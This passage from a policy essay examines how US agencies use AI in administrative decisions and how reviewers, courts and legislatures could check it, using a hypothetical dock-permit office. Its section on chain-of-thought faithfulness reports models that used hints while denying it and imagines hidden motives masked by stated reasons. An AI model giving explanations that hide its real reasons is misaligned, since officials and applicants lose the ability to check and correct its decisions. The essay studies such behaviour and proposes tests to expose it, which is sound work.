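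Supporters and critics disagree about the law's purpose. New York State United Teachers (2025), a union that backed the expansion, argued that human decisions must come before automation when the outcome could change people's lives. The Empire Center, a critic of the law, quotes a union officer who told lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." The law's history supports the critics on this point, since the legislature twice dropped human review and kept the job protections.

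### What unions can negotiate

Unions can also seek limits on AI through bargaining. In September 2025, a union filed a charge against the district attorney's office in Nassau County, New York, for using automated systems to enter case information. Its members had done this work, and they lost overtime. The LOADinG Act did not cover counties then, so the union relied on bargaining law and its contract.

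The Manhattan Institute thinks a union could now also bring such a charge under the act. The union would probably have to rely on the ban on moving duties, because the protection of working hours excludes overtime. It would also have to show that a data-entry tool was AI that directly affected the public.

Federal unions have less power to keep people doing the work. Under the main statute on federal labor relations, an agency decides how many people it employs and can choose whether to negotiate over its technology. It normally must negotiate over how to treat employees harmed by a change, and those negotiations could lead to retraining or a transfer. In March 2025, President Trump also ended collective bargaining at many agencies, citing national security.

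An agreement that protects jobs can still let staff lose their expertise. Suppose the office in the first example promised to keep all 30 officers but moved them from calculating benefits to approving the system's results. The union could consider its members' jobs safe. After ten years, the office would have more people to approve claims than it would have had without the promise, but perhaps no more who could decide a claim without the system.

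### Deference to experts who have left

Agencies also have an indirect reason to keep experts, because courts defer more to agencies on technical questions within their expertise. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that stored waste would not leak into the environment. It said that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science".

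The Court gave agencies similar leeway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a planned railroad to carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the federal railroad regulator for not studying the effects of more drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices about what an environmental review should cover.

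In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), the law professors Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron argue that agencies put this trust at risk when they automate. Legislatures gave agencies power because they have expertise and can respond flexibly to new circumstances. An agency that hands its judgment to software it doesn't understand loses both, which weakens the case for giving it that power. Calo and Citron do want agencies to adopt automated tools that add to their expertise, such as software that helps an inspector find problems she would have missed.

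This is a persuasive argument about why people should accept agencies' authority. Agencies would have a stronger incentive to keep their experts if courts stopped deferring to agencies that had lost theirs, but there is little sign that courts are doing so.

The Supreme Court has refused to defer to officials who lacked relevant expertise. In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the attorney general had tried to stop doctors from prescribing lethal drugs under Oregon's assisted suicide law. The Court doubted that Congress would leave medical judgments to an official without medical expertise. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), it noted that the IRS had no expertise in health insurance policy. But in both cases the Court was deciding whether Congress had left a legal question to that agency, not whether the agency still employed people who understood the subject. The Court also ended the requirement that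 courts defer to agencies' readings of statutes in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The asylum case *Kadia v. Gonzales* (2007) comes closer. A federal appeals court in Chicago criticized the immigration courts for repeated serious errors, which it partly blamed on a crushing workload. Judge Richard Posner wrote, "Deference is earned; it is not a birthright." But the court was reacting to mistakes in the decisions, and did not examine the staff's qualifications to decide how much to trust them.

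Courts also review an agency's decision more closely when it ignores its own experts. In *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink* (2011), an appeals court ruled against new federal grazing rules, partly because the land agency had not dealt with concerns its own specialists had raised. This protects the influence of experts while they work at an agency, but it could give political leaders a reason to do without them, since an agency with no specialists would have no internal objections in its record.

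No court appears to have refused deference because an agency had replaced its experts with AI. Someone challenging a rule written under the Transportation Department's drafting plan could cite the department's staff losses and argue that no expert judgment stood behind the rule. The department could answer that Congress gave it the choice, whoever did the analysis, and that the record supports the result. *Seven County* would help the department, because the Court based deference on the discretion Congress had granted as well as on expertise. The department would also save on salaries immediately, while it might lose a rule years later if someone sued and the judge had lost trust in it.

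## What would make the duty harder to meet with a signature alone?

A signature alone would no longer be enough if agencies had to show that their reviewers catch the AI's mistakes. Most proposals for courts would reveal more about the AI than about the official who signs. Legislatures and agencies could test the official directly, for instance by planting errors for her to find or having her decide some cases without AI. These measures take time, but an agency could adopt all of them and still spend far fewer hours than it did before AI.

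A hypothetical federal office issues permits for private docks on public lakes and receives 12,000 applications a year. Congress told it to grant a permit if the dock is in the public interest, so officers consider the effects on fish, boating and neighbors. Ten officers used to spend 75 minutes on each application, or 15,000 hours a year in total. An AI system now reads each application, recommends an outcome and drafts the reasons. An officer who only signs needs three minutes per application, so the caseload takes 600 hours, less than half of one officer's working year.

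### What courts could ask about the AI

US courts mostly review an agency's finished explanation in the same way whether or not AI wrote it. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, suggest that judges look more closely in some situations than in others. They would have a court consider three factors together:

- how much room Congress left the agency to make value judgments
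- whether the AI did substantive work, such as analysis or drafting, or only helped the agency's experts find and summarize information
- whether the subject affects people's rights or safety

Orbea and Froude wrote about regulations, but a court could use the same factors for permits. "Public interest" leaves many value judgments to the dock office, and the office's AI recommends the outcome, so a judge would review the decision closely. She could review it less closely if the statute banned docks over 40 feet and the AI only looked up measurements. Reviewing broad discretion more closely would partly reverse current practice, since courts tend to defer more when Congress has granted it. Orbea and Froude think an agency with broad discretion should take more care when it uses AI.

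The paper calls its factors preliminary, and it seems too lenient about relying on AI summaries. If the AI's summary omits a reed bed where fish spawn, the officer may approve a dock she would otherwise have refused. The paper does assume that an expert is using the tool and can check it, so an agency that had kept its experts would find its decisions easier to defend in court.

Niesel (2024), in *An Artificial Intelligence Report Card for Judicial Review*, would have courts examine the model itself, including its training data, design, intended uses, validation and performance. This could reveal a bad tool even when the explanation for a decision is good. For example, the dock office might have to admit that its model was trained on permits for small lakes and never tested on large lakes with heavy boat traffic.

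But a model can get a good report card while the officer signs everything it produces. An agency might even cite the report card as a reason not to review cases, much as Coglianese would let it rely on a tool it has shown to work. An agency that bought its model may also lack the information. Salem, in The Regulatory Review, cites a Government Accountability Office study in which more than half of the selected agencies mainly bought generative AI instead of developing it.

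Disclosure of prompts and outputs would show what officials asked the AI to do. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* lists 11 questions his organization asked the Office of Personnel Management about a proposed rule. They cover the prompts, the outputs, how staff used and checked them, and whether outsiders took part. Environmental groups demanded similar disclosure from the EPA over its plan to repeal greenhouse gas rules, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025).

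In the humanities grants case, according to the opinion of the Southern District of New York (2026), ChatGPT flagged a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses and gave a one-sentence reason about Jewish thought. The prompt had asked whether each project related "at all" to DEI, so even a faint connection was enough. A judge who saw only the termination letter would not have known how the prompt was worded. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, points out that such direct evidence of the government's motives is extremely rare.

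Ascher bases the demand for disclosure partly on court decisions about agencies' computer models, but concedes that the duty may not cover every use of AI. Congress could remove the doubt by making prompts and outputs part of the administrative record, which would also prevent many disputes over privilege. Congress would also have to require agencies to save them, because the National Archives guidance on likely federal records refers to prompts and outputs that an agency has captured and saved.

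Even a complete set of prompts doesn't show whether an officer read the application. The record would also need the review logs, including how long she had the file open and what she changed. Officials who expected their prompts to be disclosed might also write them with a future judge in mind. Public Citizen would prefer that agencies not use AI in rulemaking at all, but *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry 2026) describes the group's recommendations as harm reduction because agencies already use it.

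### Can a model explain how it decided?

Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* sets three conditions for an AI tool that could satisfy the APA. First, the tool must use the evidence accurately and be no more biased than a person. Second, it must explain its decision in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. Third, the explanation must match the steps the model took, since *Chenery* generally bars agencies from defending a decision with reasons they came up with later.

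A language model's answer can be difficult to reproduce because chance affects what the model writes. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* points out that the same model may answer the same question differently on another day. The dock office could run each application through the model several times and send the ones with inconsistent results to an officer.

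For the explanation, Ping considers chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A user can show the model a worked example, tell it to "think step-by-step", or have it split a problem into smaller ones and start with the easiest. This made models more accurate in an early study of simple arithmetic and logic problems, but Ping is skeptical. The written steps can make a model more confident in a wrong answer and hide the usual signs that it has invented something, and a plausible explanation may lead officials to trust it too much.

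Later research supports the skepticism. Researchers often test a model by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that used a hint and denied seeing it. According to *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models also sometimes correct a mistake internally but leave it in the written steps. If a note in a dock application mentioned that the regional director disliked the applicant, the model might recommend a refusal because of the note but mention only fish in its written reasons.

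Some evidence is more favorable. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three early reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing, produced substantially more faithful reasoning than ordinary models, though the test used only one kind of hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. The written steps may therefore be a better guide to how a model calculated a dock's distance from a boat channel than to why it found the dock contrary to the public interest.

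So an agency can't assume that the written reasoning meets Ping's last condition, but it can test whether it does. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors listed as decisive in a model's reasoning and checks whether the model's behavior changes as that reasoning implies. If the AI recommends refusing a dock because of the reed bed, an officer can delete the reed bed from a copy of the application and run it again. If the AI still recommends refusal, she knows the explanation was wrong or incomplete. *Position* and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) also propose using such tests to train models to give more faithful reasons.

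People may not meet this standard either. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, imagines a conscientious judge who finds two legal theories equally convincing. Each theory makes the case easy, but they favor different sides. The judge might rationally flip a coin, but could not admit it in the opinion, because neither theory treats the case as a close one. The opinion would therefore give good reasons that didn't decide the case. Cox's argument weakens the claim that people should decide because they explain themselves better, but it doesn't make a misleading explanation more useful to a dock owner who wants to know what to correct.

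### Testing the people who approve

Most oversight rules let an agency assume that its reviewers will catch errors. Green concluded that they generally can't, and would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and provide empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works before adopting it. The public would then have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

The dock office could test its plan on 300 old applications. A panel of experienced officers would settle the right result for each, and other officers would then decide the same applications, some with the AI and some without. If the officers using the AI approved most of its bad recommendations, the office could not present their approval as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review or justify using the AI without it. Public approval could be slow if every software update required a new round,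 so a legislature might require it only for major changes.

A trial also shows only how officers behave when they know someone is watching. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, written before the EU adopted the Act, describes the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Its operator had become complacent after the car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes. An officer may review dock applications for years and could become complacent after the trial ends.

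An agency could keep testing its officers by planting errors among the real cases. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. The dock office could add an application for a dock that would block a marked boat channel, with an AI recommendation to approve it. Officers would know about the tests but not which applications were fake. Someone who signed after three minutes would miss many of them, and her manager would find out. But the planted errors must resemble the AI's real ones, or officers will learn to spot the tests.

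Minimum review times address impossible workloads, but they can't ensure that officers read the applications. Twenty minutes may also be too long for a simple dock and too short for a complicated one. A daily limit of 24 applications per officer would allow the same average over an eight-hour day and let officers spend more time on the complicated ones. Courts could enforce a limit more easily than a duty to review carefully, because a breach would appear in the logs. But as with the approval rule for tax penalties, an agency could avoid the limit by automating the whole decision, so a legislature would need to prevent that.

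Publishing how often reviewers override the AI would help outsiders find offices where reviewers change almost nothing. Offices with the same override rate can miss very different numbers of errors, so agencies should also publish the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers caught. If agencies published only the override rate, managers might tell officers to reject more recommendations just to raise it.

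None of these measures ensures that officers can do the work themselves. An agency could address this by having them decide a share of cases without seeing the AI's recommendation. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could erode their skills. If dock officers decided every tenth application unaided, they would stay in practice, and new recruits would learn to decide applications themselves.

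Those applicants might get worse decisions if the AI is more accurate than the officers. The office could avoid this by revealing the AI's recommendation after the officer has recorded her decision, and asking a second officer to settle any disagreement before the applicant hears the result.

### What the measures would cost the dock office

The table shows the staff time needed if the office adopted all the measures at once. The times are assumptions, and each officer has 1,500 hours a year for casework.

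| Measure | Work each year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | 10,800 applications at 20 minutes | 3,600 |
| Cases decided without AI | 1,200 applications at 75 minutes | 1,500 |
| Planted errors | 240 tests, with 30 minutes to prepare and 20 to review each | 200 |
| Report card for the model | Four updates at 40 hours | 160 |
| Disclosure of prompts, outputs and logs | 60 court or internal appeals at two hours | 120 |
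| Tests of the AI's stated reasons | 200 applications at 15 minutes | 50 |
| Published override data | One annual report | 40 |
| Total | | 5,670 |

Orbea and Froude's factors are absent because they would guide judges without giving the office a separate task. Green's proposal would take time mainly at the start. The panel would need 375 hours to settle the 300 old applications, and the other officers would need 375 hours to decide them without the AI and another 100 with it. A report and public hearings would take 150 more, for a total of 1,000 hours.

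After that, the office would need just under four officers a year. This is more than nine times the work of signing alone, but 62% less than the office needed before AI. If the AI disagreed with the officers on 120 of the applications they decided unaided, a second officer who spent half an hour on each would add only 60 hours.

The minimum review takes most of the time, and it is also the easiest measure to satisfy without thinking. If the office has less time, it could require the 20 minutes only for refusals. With 1,800 refusals a year, this would take 510 hours more than signing alone. But the officers would then be more likely to miss docks that the AI should not have approved, and an applicant has no reason to appeal an approval that harms fish.

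The unaided cases and planted errors cost less and provide more information. Suppose the unaided cases show that the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and officers catch 60% of the planted errors. The AI would then make about 540 mistakes in the other 10,800 applications. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, officers would miss about 216 of those mistakes.

Timing also matters. An office that still had its ten officers could adopt all of these measures and have time to spare. If it had already cut its staff to one, that officer would receive nearly four years of work every year, and applicants would wait while the office looked for people who still knew how to assess dock applications.

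### A better machine instead?

Governments with authority over most of the world's population have endorsed some form of a right to a human decision, according to *The right to human decision*. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, individual treatment, and wider effects on society. He finds that none justifies it in general, and tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The tool would have to avoid flawed training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality.

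His example from Flint, Michigan, shows that preferring human judgment can lead to worse decisions. The city had a machine learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to having people choose where to dig, and crews found defective pipes far less often. People also decide inconsistently. Two dock officers might disagree about the same reed bed, and an applicant has little reason to value a human decision that depends on who opened the file.

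Huq would address excessive trust in machines through frequent audits. He doubts that individuals' requests for human review are a reliable check. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives an example of such reviews making results worse. If wealthy parents are the main people to contest their children's low but correct grades, fallible reviewers may mistakenly raise some of those grades. Rich lake owners could contest correct decisions about docks with the same result. Coglianese sides with Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) and argues for improving flawed machines instead of replacing them with people.

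Cox replies that this argument assumes we know what a better decision is. Someone has to give the AI a goal, and the people who choose it may be unsure how much a family's dock should count against a spawning ground. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. The AI may give more weight to a dock's length than to what a quiet shore means to the neighbors. But Solove and Matsumi also warn that people often review an algorithm's output poorly, so their argument does not support a quick human approval either.

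Huq made an exception for decisions with an ethical element, because he thought machines could not make them in the foreseeable future. But he was writing about tools that predict from past data, whereas today's language models can argue both sides of a dispute over a dock. His other concession has held up better. He accepts that human discretion can leave room to question those in authority and let the law develop, though he thinks other institutions could do this too.

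His alternative would also need some of the measures in the table. In Flint, a crew could dig up a pipe and see whether the tool was right. No physical check can show whether a decision is in the public interest, so an auditor of the dock office would need people who could judge an application well without first seeing the AI's answer.
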